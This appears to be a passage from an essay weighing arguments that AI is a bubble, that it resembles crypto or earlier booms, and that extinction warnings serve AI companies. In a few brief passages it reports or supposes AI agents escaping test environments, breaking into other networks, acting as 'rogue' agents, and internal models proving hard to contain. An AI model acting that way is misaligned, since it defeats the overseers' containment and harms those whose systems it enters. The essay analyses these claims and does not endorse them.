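Warren went further in her April speech, proposing to restore structural limits on what banks and other lenders can do, raise taxes on big technology companies, bring chip manufacturing to the United States, create a regulator for digital companies and hold those who cause a crash to account. The limits on lenders most directly address the danger she describes. She could defend the taxes and chip factories even if there were no bubble. Scherer objects in particular that the administration has removed rules that kept private fund managers away from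 workers' retirement accounts, and restoring those rules would protect savers whatever happens to AI.

Scherer's main recommendation is instead that politicians reject the industry's claims about AI altogether, because he thinks accepting them inflates the bubble and lets companies set the terms of debate. This advice depends on his first premise, that AI's abilities are greatly overstated. If politicians followed it and AI kept improving, they would be unprepared for the change, and voters might stop believing their warnings about debt.

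Doctorow wants to burst the bubble as soon as possible. He told Salon that investment had doubled from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion in about a year, and that the crash will be worse if the bubble grows further. This is sound advice if he is right about the bubble, but trying to burst it too early could cause a recession that would otherwise not have happened. His advice to avoid austerity after the crash is less risky. He says governments have usually responded to crashes by cutting public spending just as private spending collapses. He thinks this drives working people towards fascism and destroys skills that companies and their suppliers took years to build together.

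Ocasio-Cortez's proposed halt to new data centres would stop companies from adding to the debt she fears. But it would also be a sudden shock to companies whose share prices depend on growth, so it might set off the crash she wants to prevent. A gradual limit on borrowing would be less likely to cause one.

The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss What Anthropic’s IPO Means for the Economy* (2026) mentions Bernie Sanders's plan for a public wealth fund as one way to let the public share in AI's profits through "public equity stakes". If those who call AI a bubble are right, the government would have acquired the shares near their peak price, and the fund would lose value just when people who had lost their jobs needed it most.

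## The comparison with cryptocurrency and earlier booms

Many people on the left expect AI to disappoint because cryptocurrency had just done so. Spectre describes debunkers who see AI as "the latest crypto-style hustle". Tax Research UK (2025) treats the two as twin bubbles and asks only which will burst first.

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin is a digital token that people can hold and trade without a bank, because many computers jointly keep a record, called a blockchain, of who owns what. A non-fungible token (NFT) is a blockchain entry that names the owner of a particular item, usually a digital picture. The metaverse was a plan for shared virtual worlds where people would work, shop and meet, and Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 to pursue it.

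Promoters said blockchains would transform everything from supply chains to the sale of digital art. Gizmodo's *Crypto Promoters Say Blockchain Is the Future of AI* finds that holding Bitcoin as a long-term store of value is the only use that still shows promise. It adds that stablecoins, tokens tied to an ordinary currency, have become more prominent. Most NFTs were worthless by 2023, and few people ever spent much time in the metaverse.

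### The argument from the industry's record

The comparison rests on an argument about whom to believe:

1. For about a decade, technology companies and their investors promised that blockchains, NFTs and the metaverse would change everything.
2. None of them did.
3. Many of the same people now make the same promise about AI.
4. People whose confident promises keep failing deserve little trust.
5. Therefore AI will disappoint too.

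Matt Bruenig, founder of the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, wrote in an email to Transformer that the technology sector has "a credibility problem". It had spent the decade or so before language models on blockchains and cryptocurrencies, which seemed to him "completely useless" for producing anything. Bruenig was explaining why other people are suspicious, and he rejects the view that language models are just autocomplete. Leigh Phillips, who thinks AI is dangerous, also concedes that suspicion seems reasonable after crypto, blockchain and the metaverse.

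Diehl's list of failures in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected* also includes the gig economy, which promised freedom but often delivered insecure work, and Theranos, the blood-testing company whose founder went to prison for fraud. According to an interview in Truthout, AI arrived when the industry badly needed something new to sell, because crypto had crashed and the metaverse had fizzled out. Gita Jackson writes in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited* that "techno-cynics are all just wounded techno-optimists".

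The fifth step doesn't follow from the first four, though those are broadly right. Suppose that 10 of every 100 heavily promoted technologies turn out to be transformative, and that promoters praise all 100 equally. Their praise is then no evidence about which ones will succeed, and each technology's chance is still 10%. Now suppose that after four years 8 of the 10 successes have many paying customers, compared with 9 of the 90 failures. A technology with many paying customers then has an 8 in 17 chance of being transformative, or 47%.

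These figures are invented, but they show the argument's limits. A bad record is a reason to ignore what promoters say, but it isn't evidence that the technology will fail or a reason to discount sales, experiments or proofs that other people can check.

The same rule applies to sceptics. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checks the forecasts of Zitron, the bubble camp's best-known financial writer. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then grew by 22% in 2025, to $201 billion, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Anyone who dismisses AI companies because of the metaverse should also discount Zitron's forecasts, but it is better to look directly at the evidence in both cases.

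### What carried over from crypto to AI

Some of the people moved from one boom to the other. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had a $7.6 billion crypto arm by May 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and has also invested heavily in AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI led Worldcoin, which paid people in cryptocurrency for iris scans. Fortune (2023) described Worldcoin as a gimmick and warned that crypto promoters were trying to get into AI.

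Some buildings used for cryptocurrency have also been converted to AI. Bitcoin miners run warehouses of computers that compete to add entries to the blockchain and earn new coins for doing so. Their specialised chips are useless for AI, but the miners already have land, cooling and grid connections, which AI companies need and can wait years to get. CoreWeave, one of the financially fragile borrowers in the AI boom, could switch more easily because it mined with graphics chips, which can do both jobs. According to trainplace's *On the AI Future and the Crypto Future*, it was still using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum in 2020.

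The investment company CoinShares estimates that Bitcoin miners were earning about a third of their revenue from AI customers by November 2026, and that the share could reach half by the end of the year (Daodu, *Bitcoin Miners Now Earn a Third of Their Revenue From AI*, 2026). PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reports that Core Scientific will stop mining Bitcoin by 31 December and that CleanSpark has signed an AI lease worth $6.6 billion.

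The miners are selling Bitcoin to fund the move into AI, because they must build before their AI tenants pay rent. Bitdeer mined nearly 4,000 bitcoins in the third quarter and held just 47 at the end of it. These companies know the crypto business well and have decided that AI tenants are a better source of income than new coins, though a critic can describe them as speculators who have found the next craze. The companies could be wrong, especially if their tenants run out of money.

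Crypto's political methods carried over to AI most directly. Fairshake, a group of crypto-funded campaign committees, spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. It supported candidates who favoured the industry and attacked those who did not. Andreessen Horowitz had given it $47 million by May of that year. In August 2025 the firm helped start Leading the Future, an AI counterpart intended to match Fairshake's success (Fortune, 2025). Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist, co-founded the new group.

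Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of campaign spending, describes the AI industry's new political network as "explicitly modeled" on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the AI network $50 million between August 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries' committees spent $250 million on the 2026 midterm elections.

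The AI industry may have relied too much on its own comparison with crypto. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, succeeded because most voters paid no attention to crypto, so a candidate gained little by opposing the industry. Voters do care about AI, she argues, so an attack paid for by AI companies can help the candidate it targets.

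### Sam Bankman-Fried and AI safety

Sam Bankman-Fried connects crypto money with the fear of extinction. He was the most famous donor in effective altruism and founded the crypto exchange FTX, which investors valued at $32 billion at its peak. In 2021 he put $500 million into Anthropic through his trading firm, Alameda Research. Anthropic then had about 40 employees and no product for sale, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). His foundation also made grants for AI safety research. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

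Schneier on Security cites Sam Bankman-Fried when it describes effective altruism and longtermism as popular with "the cryptocurrency crowd". On this account, the people who warned that AI might end the world belonged to the same wealthy social circle as the people who sold worthless tokens, and a fraudster's money helped the warnings reach more people.

The worry about AI predates the crypto money, though the money and the friendships were real. Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about controlling superintelligent machines before Bitcoin existed. Crypto was also not the only source of funds. Huxiu reports that Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, led the round that raised Anthropic's first $124 million in May 2021, and that Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, also invested. Both were prominent in effective altruism. Without Bankman-Fried's investment, Anthropic might have grown more slowly,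 but its founders would have had the same fears.

Crypto money has gone to both sides of the argument about AI safety. Bankman-Fried funded people who feared AI, while Andreessen and Horowitz fund campaigns against politicians who want to regulate it. An investor's past in crypto is therefore a poor predictor of what they say about extinction.

What happened to FTX's shares in Anthropic also counts against treating AI and cryptocurrency as the same. FTX's administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay its customers and other creditors (EconoTimes, *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion*, 2026). By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, the same shares were worth about $35 billion, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. Someone who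 thinks AI is a bubble can reply that $35 billion is only a market price, and that FTX was once highly valued too.

### What did not carry over

Far more ordinary people use AI than ever used crypto. In 2021, near the height of the crypto boom, the Pew Research Center found that 16% of American adults had ever invested in, traded or used a cryptocurrency. In early 2025 it found that 34% had used ChatGPT, which is only one AI product, and use has grown since. AI and crypto differ even more in why people use them. Most people bought crypto hoping to sell it for more, but people can't resell a chatbot subscription, so those who renew one presumably want to use the chatbot.

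The companies' income shows the same difference. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, took in $7.8 billion in 2021, mostly from trading fees. Crypto prices then fell, people traded less, and its revenue dropped to $3.2 billion in 2022. Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, mainly from selling access to its models. Its customers may spend less if their profits fall or a cheaper model appears, but its models would still be useful to them if Anthropic's share price halved.

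AI has also passed tests that crypto never faced, such as whether a program it wrote runs or a proof it produced is valid. People can check these results without relying on investors' opinions. They could not test an NFT in a similar way, because its value was almost entirely what somebody else would pay for it.

Having paying customers doesn't prove that a business is sound. David Rosenthal, a computer engineer who writes DSHR's Blog (2026), argues that AI companies have created much of the demand by selling below cost, and that employers have begun to limit what their staff spend. Nobody knows how much people would buy at a price that covered all the costs. Cory Doctorow made a similar complaint about Uber in 2023, saying that it had burned $31 billion to make rides cheap and would fail when it ran out of new investors. But Uber reported its first annual operating profit as a public company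 for that year. Customers can keep buying a service after the subsidies end, although, as Doctorow noted, Uber had by then doubled its fares and halved its drivers' pay.

In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?* (2024), Molly White, who became known as a critic of crypto, wrote that she found AI tools useful for some tasks. But she thought that, like blockchains, they did many things badly and could not do what their makers promised. Her assessment of their abilities predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, but her advice to other critics has held up better. She warned, in a sentence that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes, that dismissing AI outright weakens the criticism because readers who have found it useful will stop listening.

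Jackson argues that so far AI has improved lives and livelihoods only for those who stand to get rich from it. This objection doesn't depend on the comparison with crypto, because AI that works well can do more damage to a writer's income than AI that doesn't work.

### Railways and the dot-com boom

Doctorow doubted that crypto was the right comparison. *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) separates bubbles that leave something useful behind from those that leave almost nothing. Crypto left bad digital art and a few programmers who had learned a good programming language. The dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when investors poured money into internet companies, left cheap servers and office chairs, and a generation of young people who had learned to build websites at investors' expense.

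He thought that whether AI turned out like the dot-coms or like crypto depended on whether customers would pay enough to cover the cost of running the largest models, and he doubted they would. He expected them to pay well only for important work, such as reading X-rays, where checking every answer uses up the saving. He could not think of a lucrative use where errors were acceptable. Programming has since come close, because programmers can test code before anyone relies on it, and programming now brings in a large part of the leading AI companies' revenue.

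The internet boom ruined investors even though they were right about the internet. The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Telecoms companies had laid enormous amounts of optical fibre because they expected traffic to keep growing exponentially. As DSHR's Blog explains, engineers then learned to send many colours of light down one fibre, which let it carry up to 100 times as much data. If traffic grows tenfold while each fibre carries 100 times as much, the world needs only a tenth as much fibre. Wholesale prices collapsed, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt. Much of the unused "dark" fibre later became valuable to other owners.

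Something similar could happen to AI data centres. If engineers make models much cheaper to run, each data centre can serve more customers, and the industry may have built too many. Rosenthal cites a test by Bloomberg and Vals AI in which several models built a website for an imaginary coffee company. The two best were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cost $48.99, and the Chinese model Kimi K3, which cost $11.99. One website is a tiny sample, but a fourfold price difference would worry lenders who rely on the more expensive model's future sales for repayment.

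The comparison with fibre overstates how long AI hardware stays useful, because fibre lasts for decades while AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. The models last longer than the chips because they are files that anyone with a copy can keep. Doctorow expected only small "toy" models to survive a crash because the large ones cost too much to run. The best downloadable models are now far stronger than the ones he had in mind, and companies can run them on their own machines, so a crash would leave more behind than he predicted.

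Railways are the older example. Britain's Parliament passed 272 acts for new railways in 1846, at the end of a mania for railway shares. Companies left about a third of the planned lines unbuilt, and share prices fell by more than half, but by 1850 Britain had about 6,000 miles of track. In the United States, the failure of a bank that had financed the Northern Pacific railway set off the panic of 1873 and a long depression. When the Baltimore and Ohio cut wages again in 1877, its workers began a strike that spread across the country, and soldiers helped put it down. The railways kept operating, and farmers with no other way to ship their grain spent the following decades fighting their charges.

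### Why the choice of comparison matters

Each comparison leads to different expectations of AI:

| If AI resembles | Investors | Workers | The technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | Those who sell early profit and most others lose | Savers lose money, but few jobs outside the industry change | It has few uses apart from speculation |
| Railways | Many builders go bankrupt and later owners buy cheaply | Layoffs and wage cuts in the crash, then lasting changes in most people's work | It becomes essential, and a few companies control it |
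| The dot-com boom | Most new companies fail and a few become giants | Technology workers lose their jobs and take their skills elsewhere | It spreads faster as prices fall |

All three comparisons suggest that investors will lose heavily, so a warning to savers about AI shares could cite the railways just as well as crypto. The comparisons differ in what they imply about the technology and about work, and the bubble camp needs crypto in particular for its claims about those. Politicians can wait for the crash and then deal with the damage if AI is like crypto, but if it is like the railways, then even after the crash they will have to deal with the companies that own the network.

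People usually choose the comparison after making up their minds. A critic who thinks AI is useless will think of NFTs, while the industry's leaders prefer the internet. The Spectator Australia reports that Altman wondered aloud in August 2025 whether investors were "overexcited", and that OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, compared the moment to the dot-com bubble. That comparison seems to admit a problem, but it also flatters OpenAI, because the internet succeeded and companies such as Amazon survived. The comparison also depends on how far back a writer looks at the industry's record. Bruenig starts about ten years before language models and finds mostly crypto. Starting in 1995 would add online shopping, search engines and smartphones, which the same industry promised and delivered.

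A better method is to ask what caused each outcome and whether that cause is present in AI. Crypto left little behind because most buyers wanted only to resell it. The same is true of AI shares, but people buy AI services to use them. Railway and fibre builders were ruined because too many of them borrowed to build the same thing, and there are clear signs of this in AI. On the evidence up to December 2026, AI looks much more like railways or the internet than like crypto. The crypto comparison is still a good reason to distrust promoters and watch where their political money goes.

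None of these cases helps us much in assessing the fear that AI could escape human control. Trains killed many people, but they couldn't pursue a task in ways nobody intended, as an AI system might by breaking into another company's network.

### False alarms

Some also apply the argument from a bad record to warnings about AI's dangers. Earlier predictions of catastrophe came to nothing, they reason, so this one probably will too. Phillips gives the examples of overpopulation, Y2K, "grey goo" and the Large Hadron Collider in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*.

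These alarms failed for different reasons. Y2K was the fear that computers storing years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900 and break down. The fault was real, and organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting it. Some of that work was probably unnecessary, since countries that did much less also had few problems. But because people worked to prevent a disaster, its absence is only weak evidence that the fear was unfounded.

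"Grey goo" was the idea that tiny self-copying machines might consume everything on Earth. Nobody has built such a machine, so the prediction is untested. With AI, however, several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build what people fear.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. Physicists could reassure them convincingly because cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it. Nobody can offer the same reassurance about superintelligence, because it has no natural precedent.

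A list of failed predictions of extinction also can't show that the risk is zero, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true. It does show that frightened people, including clever ones, often overestimate a danger.

Phillips answers with the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the villagers stop listening after repeated false alarms and then a wolf comes. Its moral, he writes, was never that "there's no such thing as wolves". Because false alarms make people slower to respond to a real one, each alarm should be examined carefully. The fable doesn't show that there is a wolf this time, and Phillips doesn't claim that it does. He asks readers to look at the evidence and be willing to change their minds if it shows "the actual presence of a wolf".

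## Whether warnings of extinction serve the companies and distract from present harms

Many on the left think AI companies benefit from raising false alarms about extinction. They say these warnings help sell AI and draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Both charges could be true even if AI really might kill everyone, so we can't use either to determine whether it will.

### What criti-hype means

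In a 2021 essay quoted in Jacobin, Lee Vinsel defined criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such a critic accepts the seller's account of what a technology can do but judges it bad instead of good. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the word to alarm about social media and biogenetics as well as AI.

Suppose a company sells a camera to shops, claiming that it recognises thieves by their faces before they steal anything, though in tests it did no better than chance. A sales director who has read the test results and says the camera works is lying. An engineer who says it works because she misread the results is making an honest mistake. A copywriter who promises that the camera will end shoplifting is writing ordinary hype, whether or not he believes it.

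A civil liberties campaigner who warns that the camera can read people's intentions is spreading criti-hype. She may be sincere in opposing the camera, but shopkeepers who hear her will want one. It would be more useful to say that the camera cannot read intentions and that guards who rely on it will stop innocent people.

A sincere warning can therefore still be criti-hype, but only if it exaggerates. If the camera could read intentions, the campaigner would be right. Anyone who calls a warning about AI criti-hype assumes that the danger is overstated, and needs separate evidence for that, such as Seymour's argument that language models have no goals.

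Vinsel was writing about critics outside the industry. According to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he complained in 2024 that academics who deplore the harm done by technology often study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which have hurt no one. In September 2026 Seymour and others used the word against people who build AI.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

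Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that their staff's fear of extinction was "not a marketing stunt". His posts had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for the problem (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and he kept his job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan to keep building AI.

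Many critics saw this as criti-hype. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) objected that Coxon had offered no evidence and hardly any account of how the disaster would happen, and said there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement either. It is fair to ask how AI would kill everyone, and Coxon's posts did not explain it. But Jones goes too far on self-improvement, because AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, although nobody has shown that it can improve itself without people.

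Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* points out that insiders work with models weeks before the public sees them, and with early results from future models months ahead. But they can still interpret this extra information badly, because people who already expect AI to become enormously powerful may be more likely to take such jobs, and then spend their days with colleagues who agree.

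### How a warning can sell AI

Seymour's marketing argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who warns that AI could wipe out humanity implies that it is, or soon will be, immensely powerful.
2. People who believe this invest in AI and defer to those who build it.
3. The builders add that somebody will make it anyway, so careful people should do so before careless ones.
4. Therefore warnings of extinction help the companies to raise money and go on building.

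Extinction warnings can serve the companies even when the people giving them are sincere. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. When people ask why anyone would build something with a 10% chance of killing everyone, he answers that "the risk is the justification". OpenAI, for example, was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of AI, as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

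Some warnings do sound like advertisements. A salesman could also say "Do not underestimate the power of this technology," which Coxon wrote, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). But danger doesn't always make a product attractive. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport tries to show how absurd the AI companies sound by imagining Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" carmakers exist. The example also shows why most companies don't advertise this way, since a risk of fire gives nobody a reason to buy a truck.

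With AI, the same event can be evidence of both skill and disobedience. An agent that breaks out of a test environment must be good at hacking, which may impress an investor, but a bank that wants software to handle its customers' accounts has good reason to be put off. The argument that warnings of extinction serve as marketing is therefore more convincing about investors than about customers.

The Canadian critic Paris Marx says in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue agents impress potential investors. Serazio makes a similar case to business readers in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). The warnings did not frighten investors away, since Anthropic made its record share sale ten weeks after Coxon resigned. But that doesn't show that the warnings helped, because Anthropic's sales had multiplied, which is a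 simpler reason to buy its shares.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues make the same point about an earlier surge in investment. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, just as talk of extinction became common. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the talk of extinction.

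Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, offers another explanation of how predictions about superhuman AI keep attracting investment. Ordinary hype soon fades because buyers try the product and are disappointed. "Deep hype" concerns a future so distant and vague that nobody can check it, so investors can go on believing. This explanation fits predictions that AI will transform civilisation at some unspecified time better than it fits Coxon's dated claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

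The warnings have also hurt the companies. Axios described the AI laboratories in September as "in full panic" about public opinion. If the warnings were meant to win deference from politicians, they failed in the days after Coxon resigned. Within two days, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the laboratories of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the need to beat China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails.

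Seymour's criticism is stronger when he turns to the claim that careful people should build AI first. That claim justifies starting a company only if somebody else would build the technology anyway, the new company is more careful, and its arrival doesn't make everyone hurry. OpenAI's founders wanted to offer an alternative to DeepMind, and some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, so each new company added a competitor to the race its founders were worried about.

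This reasoning fits Amodei, who agrees about the danger and keeps building, but not Coxon, who said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". He told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). His warning implies that Anthropic should not be trusted to build AI, which makes it poor advertising for the company.

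### Whether fear wins favourable rules

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, makes a broader version of the charge. In an interview published on 5 November, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she says the warnings carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the good people control it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and says he replied that only AI could kill every human.

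Gebru links the louder warnings of 2026 to defence contracts and to the share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. But she also says the companies are using the danger as "an excuse not to IPO" (not to sell shares to the public). An explanation that fits both selling shares and not selling them is hard to test. Anthropic went ahead with its sale two weeks later.

Other critics suspect that fear of extinction helps the companies get favourable rules. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator, or the law it enforces, ends up serving the industry it was meant to restrain. Safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, mention licences, limits based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures, which could keep out small developers and people who share their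 models freely.

Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year. A company with annual sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it and hardly notice. A company with annual sales of $40 million would spend half of its revenue and probably close. If it did, the larger company would benefit from the rule by having one less competitor.

This can happen, but it depends on whom a rule covers. Luccioni and LaCroix acknowledge that the effect varies with the rule's design. For example, the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would hurt the largest companies most, because its pause applies only to the most advanced systems.

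The companies' requests have also varied. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models, which fits the theory of regulatory capture. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, arguing that such rules should be federal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies.

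By 2026 OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz were paying for campaigns against politicians who wanted to regulate AI. If talk of catastrophe reliably produced laws that suited the industry, its leaders would not need to spend so much to prevent regulation. They may still want weak rules that they can help to write. The evidence suggests that companies use talk of safety when it leads to rules they like and oppose it otherwise.

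Luccioni and LaCroix make a stronger point about blame. They argue that descriptions of "rogue" agents in the Hugging Face incident presented OpenAI's security failures as unpredictable quirks of the technology, when ordinary questions about product safety and corporate responsibility would have been more appropriate. But a company can be responsible for something it cannot predict, just as a zoo with a weak fence is responsible if its tiger escapes. A person can believe that AI agents are dangerous and still hold OpenAI fully responsible for what its agents did.

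### Who else is afraid

The fear that AI could cause extinction is older than the companies accused of inventing it. Swoboda and colleagues trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to I. J. Good in 1965. They also cite Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work on why machines might seek to preserve themselves, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The companies may still profit from the fear, as Seymour claims.

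In his reply to Seymour, Phillips points out that many people outside the industry also want stronger precautions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed the 2023 statement on extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton left Google that year mainly so that he could criticise it freely, and Bengio is an academic.

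Some of Phillips's other examples support a weaker claim. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI could endanger the systems banks depend on, but a banking crisis would not cause human extinction. Phillips also mentions the UK's AI Security Institute, a government agency that now focuses on cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. He claims only that one need not find extinction especially plausible to think that advanced AI is much more dangerous than people who talk of criti-hype admit.

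Some insiders have given up money to speak. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026). The enormous publicity he gained can be valuable too, but resigning for it just before his employer's public share sale would be an odd plan.

Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers told American financial regulators that OpenAI's contracts discouraged employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company that profited from every alarming statement would have no reason to discourage such reports, though it might want alarming statements to come only from its executives.

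Employees have expressed similar fears in private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources on debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, those models had been hard to contain or control. Some people thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

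OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold models back. Admitting this is costly, because a company that cannot release its best product loses sales. But nobody outside the companies can examine these models, and a rumour that a company's secret product is too powerful to sell could also excite investors.

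Two dozen people describing arguments among colleagues are harder to dismiss as advertising than one executive speaking in public, although the sources were anonymous and some probably owned shares. The report is good evidence that the fear is sincere and common, but weaker evidence that it is justified, since the employees may have influenced one another.

### How much an interested warning is worth

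In probability theory, a warning is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. The figures in this example are invented to show how the reasoning works and are not estimates of the real risk.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a company builds a new technology that is seriously dangerous half the time. Because warnings attract investors, the company warns the public in 80% of the dangerous cases but also in 60% of the safe ones. Among the cases with a warning, an employee then resigns in protest, at real personal sacrifice, in 30% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones.

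| | Dangerous | Safe | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| The company warns | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| The company warns and an employee resigns | 120 | 15 | 89% |

The company's warning raises the probability of danger only from 50% to 57%, because the company would often have said the same thing without any danger. The resignation then raises it to 89%, because few people give up money over a danger that isn't there. Hubinger's warning is evidence of intermediate strength, because he contradicted any suggestion that his employer had the problem under control but kept his job.

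Self-interest weakens a warning as evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Suppose the probability of danger is 50% before a company warns of it. If the company would warn in 60% of cases whether or not there was danger, the probability would stay at 50% after the warning. It would fall below 50% only if companies were more likely to warn about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, and few people who call the warnings marketing claim that.

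Ball's criticism of insiders affects a different number, the share of safe cases in which an employee resigns. If AI companies attract people inclined to believe in catastrophe, sincere employees will resign more often over dangers that don't exist. If that share is 20% instead of 5%, 60 of the safe cases include a resignation, and the probability of danger after both warnings is 67%.

The starting estimate matters even more. Someone who first thought that only 10 of the 1,000 technologies were dangerous would end with a probability of about 7%, even with the original figures. This person should take the warnings seriously, since the probability has risen about sevenfold, but can still reasonably expect no disaster. Different starting estimates also explain why the same resignation convinced some readers and left others unmoved.

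The calculation assumes that the resignation adds new information. If Coxon resigned only because Anthropic's executives had persuaded him, he would mostly be repeating their warning. He had worked on training models at both companies, so he had evidence of his own, but he had also heard what the people around him believed.

### The distraction argument

The other charge against the warnings is distraction. In 2023 the editors of the scientific journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues collected arguments of this kind from the media and put them into a formal version:

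1. Talk of existential risk increases investment and hype, lets executives dominate discussion of policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

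They find little support for any of the four effects:

| Claimed effect | Objection |
|---|---|
| More investment and hype | ChatGPT explains the investment better, and some of the money could pay for work on present harms |
| Executives dominate policy | They do so in many industries, such as tobacco and energy, and usually by playing down risks |
| Companies steer debate towards the future | They also react to present embarrassments, as when Google withdrew an image generator that produced historically false pictures |
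| Politicians legislate for future systems | Newsom vetoed the bill about catastrophic risk and signed several about deepfakes and other fake content |

Even if all four effects were real, attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. A person who starts reading about extinction may go on to read about surveillance. Swoboda and colleagues say that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady as talk of extinction increased, and that organisations in the field kept their funding. In 2021, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year.

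These objections mostly show that the distraction argument lacks evidence, not that no distraction occurs. Nobody can say what the foundation would have given if extinction had never been in the news. Newsom's veto is also an ambiguous example, because California's legislators spent much of a year on a bill that failed and could have used the time for something else. Swoboda and colleagues themselves accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

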